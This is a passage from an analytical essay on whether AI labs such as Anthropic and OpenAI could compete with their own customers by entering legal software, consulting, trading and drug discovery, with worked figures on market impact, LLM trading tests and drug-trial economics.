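Publicity about Claude's legal plugin brought more requests for demonstrations to Spellbook, a smaller company that sells contract-review software, according to Sacra's *Foundation Models Expand Legal Funnel*, which draws on an interview with Spellbook's chief executive. In his account, lawyers tried a general tool, liked the idea, and looked for software that already fitted their work. He has an obvious interest in telling it that way, but Harvey's growth over the same months suggests something similar. Then Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which also reviews contracts, and Spellbook moved much of its model spending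 to OpenAI, as Forbes reported in November.

So Anthropic lost revenue from a customer it had started competing with, which is the cost L in the earlier inequality. Spellbook could switch easily because OpenAI sold a model that was about as good. OpenAI also sells products for office work, so Spellbook may have to switch again. But when an application company can switch between labs, any lab that competes with it risks losing the revenue it gets from that company.

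There is much less evidence of displacement in design so far. Claude Design makes prototypes, page layouts and branded material from a conversation, which overlaps with what people do in Figma and Canva. A marketing team that needs a quick slide or mock-up might no longer open either program. Professional designers have more reason to stay, because they have to share files with colleagues and adjust every detail by hand. Anthropic's accounts don't show how many people have switched, because they divide revenue into usage (79% in the first nine months of 2026) and subscriptions (21%), with no separate line for design.

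That may be because Anthropic doesn't need Claude Design to pay for itself. People who already subscribe to Claude for coding or writing get the design tool in the same plan, and may cancel a separate design subscription. Microsoft has long bundled its office programs for much the same reason. Anthropic has since added editable documents and slides to Claude, and in September 2026 it began merging Cowork with its ordinary chat product so that subscribers can hand over longer tasks without choosing a separate tool.

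OpenAI has followed a similar path. It relaunched Codex in April 2025, two months after Claude Code's first release, and in early 2026 it introduced Frontier, a platform for companies to build and supervise their own AI agents. It now sells ChatGPT Work for general office tasks. Google can put Gemini into the documents and email that its Workspace customers already use. An application company that worries about one lab entering its market probably has reason to worry about all three, though competition among them also keeps models available to Spellbook.

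### The labs become consultants

Both labs also set up service companies in 2026 to install AI inside client firms. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI created its consulting company in May, and that in 2025 it bought a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys and runs service businesses. Anthropic began a partner program in March, with an initial $100 million for training and support, and it relies heavily on the big consultancies. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and KPMG is putting Cowork into the software it uses with clients.

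The labs have good reasons to do this work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo expect such reorganising to earn much of AI's profit, and until now other companies have mostly done it. PwC, for example, reportedly cut one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. A client would pay far more for that than for the tokens it took, and whoever does the work also learns which tasks the models still fail at.

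Consulting, however, grows only as fast as a company can hire and train people. It also makes the labs compete with the consultancies that sell their models, much as Claude Code made Anthropic compete with Cursor. The labs are in a weaker position here, because Deloitte doesn't depend on one supplier and has client relationships that a new company would need years to build. OpenAI's stake in Thrive Holdings goes further than anything the labs have done in software, since Thrive's businesses do accounting and IT work themselves instead of selling tools for it. That is close to the operator outcome, though OpenAI owns only part of Thrive Holdings.

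### Why a lab's products can still fail

Labs have their own models and the lowest costs, and OpenAI also had an enormous audience when it opened the GPT Store in January 2024. The store let people publish custom versions of ChatGPT for particular tasks, and users had already made more than three million of them. OpenAI planned to pay builders according to how much people used their versions. The store never became an important business for the builders or for OpenAI.

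Most custom GPTs were a set of instructions and perhaps a few files, so a good one was easy to copy and hard to charge for. Few did anything that users couldn't do about as well by typing the instructions into ChatGPT themselves, so nobody had to displace them. Claude Code succeeded under nearly the opposite conditions. It made the model far more useful by letting it read a whole project, run the code and fix its own mistakes, and programmers could see within minutes whether it had worked.

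Labs can also build products faster than they used to, since AI now writes most of their code, but they won't necessarily win markets faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

The gap between the first two numbers is about what you would expect if writing code is a minority of the work. Suppose AI makes a team 2.8 times as fast at coding and no faster at anything else. Its releases will rise by 30% if coding used to take about 36% of the time per release. The rest of the time goes to deciding what to build, reviewing it, testing it and getting it to users. A lab could speed up more of those steps with better agents, but so could any company that rents the same agents.

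Downloads are a harder limit, since people don't need a third calendar app just because it was cheap to make. When more products compete for the same users, each wins fewer of them on average, and most products from a lab that launches in every category will be ignored. But download counts miss software built for internal use. A law firm that builds a litigation tool for its own staff, as the partner at Quinn Emanuel did, has no reason to release it, so some of the extra code may be replacing purchased software without adding to downloads.

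## Could a lab enter finance directly?

Abramovitch thinks labs are most likely to use their models themselves in finance. A lab could sell tools to banks and funds, run a financial service that needs a licence, or trade with its own money. Labs have sold many tools and taken a small step toward running a service, but there is no public record of a lab trading with its own money.

### Selling tools to banks and funds

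On May 5, 2026, Anthropic released ten agent templates for financial work. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* describes one that drafts pitchbooks, the slide decks bankers use to win clients, and others that screen new customers' identity papers or close a company's books at month-end. FactSet's shares fell by as much as 8.1% and Morningstar's by more than 3%, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks* (2026), although both companies supply data to Claude. On May 4, Anthropic had disclosed a $1.5 billion joint venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs to bring Claude into mid-sized companies (Quartz, 2026).

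OpenAI followed on September 10 with a version of ChatGPT for bankers and equity analysts. Morgan Stanley and Evercore helped design it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services* (2026). OpenAI hosts data from PitchBook, Crunchbase and others on its own servers, so banks can use the data without separate contracts. OpenAI still sells its API to developers of financial software, so this is another example of the rival-product outcome.

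Hedge funds buy from the labs too. All 400 or so employees of Walleye Capital use Claude Code. At Balyasny, 95% of the investment team uses a research system built on OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *How Balyasny Asset Management built an AI research engine* (2026). A lab that opened a trading desk would compete with these customers. Reuters' *Anthropic deepens finance push with 10 new AI agents for banks insurers* reports that Anthropic has said it wants to help its customers get better results, not replace them.

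### Running a financial service

The closest any lab has come to entering finance directly is ChatGPT's personal finance tool. OpenAI launched it in May 2026, a month after hiring the team behind Hiro, a consumer finance start-up. Users connect their accounts and ask questions about their money (Quartz, 2026), which stays with their bank.

In the US, a lab would need a charter to run a bank, and it would generally have to register as an investment adviser to give paid, personal advice on securities. A lab can already charge a subscription for answering questions about money, so it would need a good reason to take on capital requirements, inspections and liability for bad advice.

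### Is any lab trading already?

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* mentions rumours that Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the lab run by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is trading internally, but gives no evidence. In its July 2025 message to staff and investors, SSI (2025) spoke only of building superintelligence.

A lab's silence about trading is weak evidence either way, since a trader with a working method has good reason to hide it. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* (Izydorczyk, 2026) makes this argument about AI trading in general. Anthropic would now have trouble hiding a large trading desk. Its listing documents put all its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 under usage and subscriptions. Trading profits could appear elsewhere in the accounts as investment gains, but shareholders would ask about gains of billions of dollars.

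### From a signal to a spent edge

If a lab wants its model to predict from earnings reports which shares will rise, the model needs information that the share price doesn't already reflect. A company's shares can fall after it reports excellent profits because investors expected even better ones.

The lab would then test the model on past reports, where errors in timing can make a losing rule look profitable. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule of buying a share after good results and betting against it after bad ones. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade. When he used the minute of publication and traded at the next opening, it lost 0.067%. In the first test, 178 of the headlines had come out after the closing price at which the rule supposedly traded.

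The model may also remember the test period from its training. Wang gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual shares had moved during stretches of 2022. The correlation between its ranking and the real one was 0.69. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, too low to distinguish from chance. A lab has an advantage here because it can train a model only on text from before a certain date and test it on later periods, which few trading firms could afford to do with a large model.

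A lab would also need data, capital and speed. Jane Street, the most profitable of the specialist trading firms, has petabytes of data, and its records of its own trades aren't for sale. Some of its strategies have to respond within 100 nanoseconds, far too fast for a large language model. Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading, a rival, says in Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI* that such models are good at predicting prices a minute ahead but too slow to profit from it. Yet Wang found no measurable price movement left to capture an hour after a headline appeared. A lab would probably do better to hold shares for days or weeks, when judgement matters more than speed.

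Finally, the lab trades, and its own orders start to reduce its edge. Other firms that spot the same pattern eliminate the rest.

### Why more money doesn't bring much more profit

A large order pushes the price up while the buyer is still buying. Wang's simulator estimates this cost, called market impact, with a common formula that multiplies the stock's typical daily price movement by the square root of the order's fraction of average daily trading volume.

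Suppose a company's shares move 2% on a typical day, with $1 billion worth traded, and a lab's model correctly predicts a rise of 0.5%.

| Order | Cost of market impact | Gain left | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.06% | 0.44% | $4,400 |
| $10 million | 0.20% | 0.30% | $30,000 |
| $28 million | 0.33% | 0.17% | $46,000 |
| $50 million | 0.45% | 0.05% | $26,000 |
| $100 million | 0.63% | −0.13% | −$132,000 |

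Raising the order from $10 million to $28 million nearly triples the money at risk but increases the profit by only about half. Above $28 million, a larger order earns less. The table also leaves out the cost of selling the shares afterwards.

At $46,000 a trade, making $1 billion a year would take about 86 trades every working day. The 500 largest US companies publish about 2,000 earnings reports a year, so a model that was right about every one would make about $93 million. The best possible profit rises with the cube of the edge, so if the model could predict moves of 1%, it would make about $740 million. If competitors had taken half of the 0.5% rise before the lab bought, its best profit per trade would fall to under $6,000. This supports Abramovitch's claim that sharing an edge destroys most of its value, and also means that a small edge is worth very little even to a firm that has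 it alone.

### How much money is there to win?

Abramovitch puts the industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, with as much as $50 billion of it going to one firm. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) reports that in 2025 banks earned $260.7 billion from trading and other firms earned $114 billion. The total is nearly twice his figure, but banks earn much of their share by arranging complicated trades for clients, which takes relationships that a lab doesn't have. The better target for a lab is the $84.3 billion that non-bank firms made by trading and investing their own capital, and even that figure had risen almost 60% in one year.

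Jane Street made $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, and by mid-August 2026 it had already made more than $40 billion (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). But Jane Street is exceptional. Sen (2026) put Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading at just over $12 billion each. Some of Jane Street's trading revenue also comes from owning part of a lab. Private investments, mostly its stake in Anthropic, added about $830 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Bloomberg, 2025, *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic*).

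Trading could not pay for a frontier lab. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $39.6 billion a year on computing and infrastructure, the same amount Jane Street earned in 2025. According to Brookings, OpenAI planned to spend $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years. That is at least $140 billion a year, more than all the non-bank trading firms took in together.

Trading could still add a lot to a lab's profit, because it has much better margins than selling tokens. Jane Street kept $10.3 billion of its $16.1 billion revenue as profit in the first quarter of 2026, or 64%. A lab that matched Citadel Securities' revenue at that margin would make about $7.8 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's annualized adjusted operating profit of about $10 billion in the third quarter. The lab in the earlier hypothetical example made $5 billion a year from trading before costs, which would already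 make it one of the larger trading firms.

The risk is on the same scale. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, nearly as much as Anthropic's revenue for the whole third quarter. Jane Street could absorb the loss because it had made far more earlier in the year. A lab with fixed computing bills and no such profits might have to sell its positions at the worst moment.

### Can language models beat the market?

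Public tests mostly suggest that a lab could not enter finance directly by having its models pick stocks. Wang ran six models through three periods of the US stock market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and most of 2026. Each agent started with $100,000 and chose among 56 large companies every five trading days. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after subtracting what the portfolio earned by following the market or a style such as growth stocks. The agents' choices did little better than random shares from the same sector. In trials with two of the models, the agents earned as much when Wang took away their headlines. Two runs of the same model, differing only by chance, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so one impressive result is weak evidence of skill.

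A second study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), tested agents before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 sharp share-price falls on bad news. No agent beat simple bets such as buying after every fall. Given only a company's ticker and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of announcements before its training data ended and 53.3% of those after. When it could see company names, an agent built on Google's Gemini earned 0.33% per announcement before that date and lost 0.26% afterwards.

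Trials in live markets avoid the memory problem. Alpha Arena, a contest run by the start-up Nof1, gave each model $10,000 to trade. Four of the six models in the first season lost money, and together they lost about 30%, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that in a later round of four two-week contests with eight models, only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. One blogger who followed 11 such arenas found that the median model made money in only two. These contests are short, and the models lacked a good hedge fund's private research and cheap, fast trading.

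Models do better on narrower questions. In a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in late 2025. But a fund needs to predict share prices, and Wang's results suggest that this is much harder.

None of this rules out an edge for a lab's best unreleased model. Wang used mid-sized models, and anyone whose agent worked would probably stop publishing. The most awkward result for Abramovitch is in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), which compared frontier models on 416 situations from live cryptocurrency trading and found the quality of their decisions statistically indistinguishable. If that holds in other markets, being a few months ahead in general ability won't give a lab much of a trading advantage.

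The hedge fund Situational Awareness, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, spends $49,315 a day on Claude, about $18 million a year, and lost 65% in a quarter, according to *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* (Duprey, 2026). It had made large bets on AI companies with borrowed money, and its lenders put pressure on it when those shares fell, according to Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* (2026). The loss is limited evidence about whether a lab could succeed in finance, because it mostly shows the risk of borrowing.

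### Competitors that train their own models

Trading firms have been turning themselves into AI labs. Jane Street has bought $6 billion of computing from the cloud company CoreWeave, and Hudson River trains models in a datacentre inside a Norwegian mountain. According to Blockworks, both build their own models because general ones, even Anthropic's Mythos, don't suit forecasting prices two minutes ahead from years of market data. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, and the hedge fund Bridgewater trained a model on data labelled by Bridgewater's experts. PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT* reports that the model outperformed GPT, Claude and Gemini in the two companies' tests.

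So a lab might be better than trading firms at reading documents but behind them in almost everything else a trader needs. It could close some of the gap by hiring, as Abramovitch says, but it can't quickly acquire twenty years of trading records. Anthropic would also be competing with one of its own shareholders.

### Licences, secrets and clients

Licensing would slow a lab less than people might expect. In the US, a company that invests only its own money usually needs no adviser's licence, though it generally must register as a dealer if it makes markets for others. The EU also requires authorisation for high-frequency trading, even with a firm's own money. Opening a fund for outside investors, the indirect sale of information described earlier, would subject a lab to more regulation than trading its own money at low frequency.

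The rules on conduct are harder to comply with. A trading agent might learn to move the price by placing orders it plans to cancel. That is illegal manipulation, and the lab would be responsible for it.

Inside information is a bigger problem, because a lab's customers give it so much. Suppose a banker uses ChatGPT to prepare a takeover that will send the target's shares up 30%. A lab that bought those shares first would be breaking the law. It would also be in legal trouble if it had trained its trading model on the banker's files, even if no employee had read them. OpenAI says it doesn't train on firms' business data by default, and Anthropic's head of financial products has said its finance training uses no client data, according to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic rolls out financial services agents*. Clients accept those promises partly because the lab has little to gain by breaking them,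 which would change if it had a trading desk.

Banks advise clients and trade in the same markets, with internal barriers between the two, and clients tolerate it. A lab could similarly set up its trading desk as a separate company. But the desk would only be worth having if it got a better model than customers did, and hedge funds that found this out could move to another lab. In the earlier trading example, keeping the model to itself stopped being worthwhile once the lab lost $3.2 billion a year in other business. That is about 5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter, and financial firms may well account for more.

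Labs also produce information that moves markets. Their launches can move share prices, as happened to FactSet in May. Even a release date can be worth money. In December 2025, four individual accounts on the betting site Polymarket, not OpenAI's own, made over $13,000 by predicting when the company would release a model, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

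A much larger case came on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and did not name the algorithms. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, the news site Bloomingbit reported. Bitcoin uses cryptographic signatures to establish who may spend a coin, so investors could worry without knowing which algorithms were affected.

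Neither company has a publicly known trading desk. A lab with one would need to keep such a finding from its traders, or stop them from trading anything it might affect, which could include bank shares as well as cryptocurrencies. Even then, a desk using the same unreleased model could find the weakness itself. US law generally lets investors trade on their own research, and short sellers do so routinely. The EU's cryptocurrency rules are stricter about unpublished information that could move a coin's price. Even if the trading were legal, governments would have reason to doubt the next warning from a lab that had profited from a security flaw while deciding when to disclose it.

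## Could a lab become a drug company?

Labs have gone further into drug discovery than into trading. Alphabet, Google's parent, has a drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic has built a biology laboratory and is developing treatments of its own. By late November 2026 neither had announced a drug in human trials.

### Who has entered, and how far they have got

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, set up Isomorphic Labs within Alphabet in 2021. It builds on AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape, which is useful because most drugs work by attaching to a protein. Its newer system, IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly a molecule will attach, so chemists can choose which molecules are worth making. The company reported in February 2026 that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how molecules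 fit into proteins.

Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion on November 17, 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). It runs its own drug programmes and shares others with larger companies. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis together paid it $82.5 million upfront and promised up to $2.9 billion more if the work succeeded. Merck (MSD outside North America) signed a deal with it on November 19, 2026. Isomorphic will design molecules against a cancer target, while Merck will supply data and handle testing, manufacture and sale, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026).

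Isomorphic has moved toward human trials more slowly than it planned. It first aimed to start them by the end of 2025 and then moved the date to the end of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026). Six weeks before the second deadline, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported good results in cancer and immunology, but only from preclinical work, which is done before any tests in people.

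Anthropic's first step was to buy a team of researchers. In April 2026 it paid just over $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, a startup about eight months old with no publicly known product and fewer than ten staff, nearly all former Genentech researchers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*. That is more than $40 million per employee. Abramovitch cited the purchase as evidence that labs would start using their models to run businesses. But *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* (Muppidi and Palazzolo, 2026) reported that the team was joining a group that made tools for the biotech industry, which suggested that Anthropic planned to supply biotech companies rather than become one.

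Abramovitch's interpretation looked more plausible by the end of June, when Anthropic announced its own drug discovery programme alongside Claude Science, a research tool for scientists. In September it confirmed that it had a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area (Reuters, *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, 2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, has also moved to Anthropic.

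Anthropic's most advanced known treatment came from another purchase, Mithril Medicine, which Cody Tranbarger founded and ran alone. He was working on two rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy and used Claude to coordinate contracts, shipping and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. In under 18 months he took one treatment from an idea to tests in mice, with encouraging first results, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*. Anthropic expects human trials to start no earlier than the end of 2028.

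OpenAI has mostly stuck to tools and partnerships. In 2024 it agreed to build drug-development software with Sanofi and Formation Bio. In 2025 it reported that a small model it had trained with Retro Biosciences, a start-up working on ageing, had redesigned proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. Its ChatGPT Health, launched in early 2026, lets users connect their medical records.

### How a drug gets made

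A drug programme starts with a target, usually a protein whose behaviour the researchers want to change. They look for a molecule that attaches to it, then adjust the molecule so that the body absorbs it and it affects little besides the target. They test it in cells and animals to judge whether it is safe enough to give to people. Phase 1 trials check safety in a few dozen people, and phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands. If a regulator reviews the evidence and approves the drug, the company still has to make it to a consistent standard and persuade doctors to prescribe it and insurers to cover it.

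The table's times and success rates for human trials and approval come from a 2021 report by the trade body BIO, which covered 2011 to 2020. The costs, and all the figures for the two earlier steps, come from *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010).

| Step | Years | Cost of one attempt | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and a molecule | 4.5 | $14 million | 51% |
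| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 | $5 million | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 | $15 million | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 | $40 million | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 | $150 million | 58% |
| Approval | 1.3 | $40 million | 91% |

The cost figures are old, and today's costs are higher. Deloitte estimated that a new drug cost the largest companies an average of about $2.2 billion in 2024, including failures. The proportions are still useful. Of 100 drugs that enter human trials, about eight reach patients, and phase 2 has the lowest success rate of any step.

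### Which steps does a better model speed up?

Models help most before human trials. Claude designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, and Anthropic did not use its most capable model. Divergence Labs, which is developing a food allergy drug, had Claude produce about 35,000 antibody designs in a month with almost no human help. Early screening found 20 that could pull the antibody behind allergic reactions off immune cells, three of which did so better than the standard drug.

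Laboratory work speeds up less because a person or machine has to make and test each molecule. BigHat Biosciences, which combines Claude with an automated laboratory, tested about 1,010 variants of its molecules in ten weeks. The best variant attached to its target more than ten times as strongly as the original.

In the later stages of drug development, models mostly save time on paperwork. Enveda, another of Anthropic's partners, gave Claude 1,061 pages of manufacturing records. Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed, and people spent under three hours on the review instead of more than 25. Claude also took four hours to draft a regulatory document that normally takes about three months. Three months is only about 2% of the ten and a half years between the start of phase 1 and approval. Dataconomy reports that Anthropic's head of life sciences,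 Eric Kauderer-Abrams, has said AI can't shorten clinical trials.

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, is more hopeful. In The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*, he estimates that AI could cut the time from a finished drug candidate to approval from twelve years to seven or eight. He divides the twelve years into waiting for information, waiting for people and organisations to act, and waiting for biology. The first two make up about 40%, or 4.8 years. Removing them entirely would leave 7.2 years, so his estimate assumes that AI will eliminate nearly all of both. That seems optimistic, because trials still have to recruit patients one at a time.

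### Faster discovery or fewer failures?

Suppose a drug needs four years of discovery and otherwise moves at the average pace. It takes 4 + 1 + 10.5 = 15.5 years to reach patients. If a model cuts discovery to one year, the total falls to 12.5 years, a reduction of only 19%.

If AI doubled the phase 2 success rate from 29% to 58% without changing the timing, about 16 of every 100 drugs entering trials would reach patients instead of eight. This is close to Narasimhan's hope of raising the success rate from 8% to 16%. The last column uses the old costs above and assumes that faster discovery also costs a quarter as much.

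| | Years to approval | Approved, per 100 entering trials | Spending per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 15.5 | 8 | $1.20 billion |
| One year of discovery | 12.5 | 8 | $0.96 billion |
| Phase 2 success doubled | 15.5 | 16 | $0.77 billion |

Fewer failures save more money than speed does, because the company pays for fewer trials of drugs that don't work and has to discover half as many molecules for each approval. The table omits the fact that a drug that arrives three years sooner also earns sooner. That makes its future profits worth about a third more today if investors want a 10% annual return, whereas doubling the success rate doubles the expected profits.

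AI's clearest results are in designing molecules, but choosing the right target is the more valuable problem. Many drugs fail in phase 2 because they act on the wrong target, however well they bind to it. Narasimhan calls this choice the biggest remaining challenge. A few projects are working on it. The Column Group, an investment firm, is setting up a company called Pleiades, which has used Claude to assess 45 pairings of a target with a disease. But nobody will know whether those assessments were good until patients have taken the drugs, which could be a decade away.

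### What have AI-designed drugs done in trials?

Other companies began designing drugs with AI earlier, so their results are the best guide to what the labs can expect. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, counted 24 such drugs that had finished phase 1 by the end of 2023. Of these, 21 (88%) succeeded, compared with 52% for drugs in general. In phase 2, four of ten succeeded.

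The phase 1 result is hard to explain by luck, though companies may have sent their safest molecules into trials first. The phase 2 result could easily be luck, because even if AI-designed drugs had the ordinary 29% chance of success, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least four out of ten succeeding. If both rates held and phase 3 and approval went as usual, 18% of AI-designed drugs entering trials would reach patients, but the phase 2 rate, which is the more important of the two, is based on ten drugs.

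Results from individual trials are similarly mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres. That is encouraging in a disease where lung capacity normally declines, but the groups were small and the margins of error overlapped.

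Recursion was less successful with REC-994, an existing compound that its software had matched to a disease of the brain's blood vessels. The drug was safe in a trial of 62 patients, and scans suggested some benefit at the highest dose. Longer follow-up didn't confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

The largest success is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics designed with Schrödinger's software, which combines physics simulations with machine learning. In December 2025 Takeda reported that in two phase 3 trials with about 1,800 participants in total, more than half of the patients taking it had at least 90% clearer skin after 16 weeks. People disagree about whether to call it an AI drug, since much of the design relied on physics. The target was also low-risk, because Bristol Myers Squibb already sold a pill that acts on the same protein. Software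 therefore helped most where researchers already knew which protein to target.

### What a patent protects

A short lead could be worth more in drugs than in software or trading because of patents. Suppose a lab's best model is six months ahead and finds a molecule that competitors' models can't yet find. If the lab patents the molecule, the patent lasts 20 years from filing, and rivals can't sell the molecule during that time, even though they may be able to design it six months later.

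Much of the 20-year patent term passes before the drug earns anything. If the lab files when it chooses the molecule, a year of laboratory tests and 10.5 years of trials and review leave 8.5 years. US law can restore up to five years of the lost time, for a total of up to 13.5. Shorter trials would lengthen this period, but faster discovery would not, because the patent term starts only when discovery ends.

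A patent on a molecule also doesn't stop a rival from designing another one for the same target, as happened with zasocitinib. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected Amgen's claim to a whole class of cholesterol-lowering antibodies, because Amgen had shown others how to make only some of them. So a lab that discovered a promising target would probably have to share the market with any rival that could design its own molecule. A rival that did so six months later would have to pay for its own trials, but it might finish them only six months after the lab.

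A patent on a way of treating a disease can also cover rivals' drugs. Bristol Myers Squibb and its partner Ono held patents on using a type of antibody against cancer, and they sued Merck over its own antibody of that type, Keytruda. Merck settled in 2017 for $625 million plus a royalty on sales. A lab whose model discovers a new way to treat a disease might similarly be able to collect from rivals.

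Using AI to design a drug may also make it harder to patent, because US courts accept only people as inventors. A company that relied on a model for nearly all of a design, as Divergence Labs did, might have to show what its scientists contributed. Drug companies also have some protection besides patents. For seven years after approving a drug for a rare disease, US regulators won't approve the same drug from another company for that disease, which would help Anthropic in muscular dystrophy.

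Competitors can match the design models more easily than the drugs. DeepMind and Isomorphic announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 and restricted its commercial use. Six months later, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a free model of similar accuracy. Claude Science can now connect to Boltz-1's successor. This may be why Isomorphic keeps IsoDDE private and supplies its partners with designs.

### Own the drug, license it or sell the tools?

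A lab that finds a promising molecule could pay for the trials itself and keep the profits. Or it could license the molecule to a drug company for an upfront payment, payments at agreed milestones and a royalty (a percentage of sales). It could also leave discovery to drug companies and sell them the software.

To compare the first two choices, suppose a molecule is ready for phase 1. If it succeeds, it will have sales of $1 billion a year for ten years and earn its owner $500 million a year in profit. A drug company offers the lab $20 million now, $400 million on approval and 8% of sales. The table shows what each choice is worth today to a lab that wants a 10% annual return, using the trial costs and times above. The sales and payments are invented.

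| Chance that the drug reaches patients | Keep it | License it |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $47 million | $46 million |
| 16% | $126 million | $73 million |

At the ordinary success rate, licensing a drug and keeping it are worth about the same, but licensing is much safer because the lab gets $20 million even if the drug fails in its first trial. At double the success rate, keeping the drug is worth far more. A lab whose model only finds ordinary molecules faster should license them, while a lab that trusts its model to pick drugs that are more likely to succeed should keep them. Drug companies know this too, and may wonder why a lab is willing to license a drug.

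Isomorphic licenses some molecules and keeps others. Nimbus sold the company that owned zasocitinib to Takeda for $4 billion upfront and up to $2 billion more, and Takeda paid for the phase 3 trials. A lab could afford to develop a drug further than Nimbus did. An approved drug costs $1.2 billion in the first row of the earlier table, and Anthropic spends that much on computing and infrastructure in about eleven days at its third-quarter rate.

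Time is the larger obstacle for a company with impatient investors. Anthropic intends to use drug discovery to help show that it can keep growing after its listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*. But if the muscular dystrophy treatment entered trials at the end of 2028 and moved at the average pace, it would go on sale in 2039. Drugs for rare diseases often move faster because regulators accept smaller trials, and BIO found that about 17% of those entering trials were approved, twice the usual rate. Even so, Anthropic shouldn't expect any drug sales before the 2030s.

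Selling tools to drug companies brings in money now. Novo Nordisk agreed in September to use Claude Science (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*), and Bristol Myers Squibb uses Claude to plan early trials and estimate their chances of success. By Narasimhan's figures, big drug companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development. If Anthropic collected 1% of that, it would earn $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year, or 2% to 3% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter. One successful drug could bring in as much, but only after years of trials and most likely several failures.

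EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warns that drug companies may start to see a lab as a rival if it both supplies them and develops its own drugs. Anthropic has responded by working on rare and neglected diseases. Its executives said this avoids competing with its pharmaceutical customers and shows the company what tools those customers need, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026).

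That works for diseases nobody else wants to treat, but not all rare diseases are neglected. Sarepta launched a gene therapy for Duchenne, the best-known childhood muscular dystrophy, at $3.2 million per patient, and many large drug companies now have rare-disease divisions. If the Mithril treatment works, Anthropic may have entered a market its customers care about.

Anthropic's safeguards restrict some biology work on its strongest models, and its verification programme relaxes them for institutions it trusts. If Anthropic developed its own drugs, a drug company with a competing treatment would have to apply to Anthropic, its competitor, for fuller access to those models.

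## How much do labs depend on the businesses they would displace?

Anthropic chose to work on rare and neglected diseases partly because drug companies are its customers. A lab has the same reason to be careful in any industry where it sells models to companies it could replace. That reason is stronger when those companies pay the lab more and can switch to other models more easily.

### Who pays the labs?

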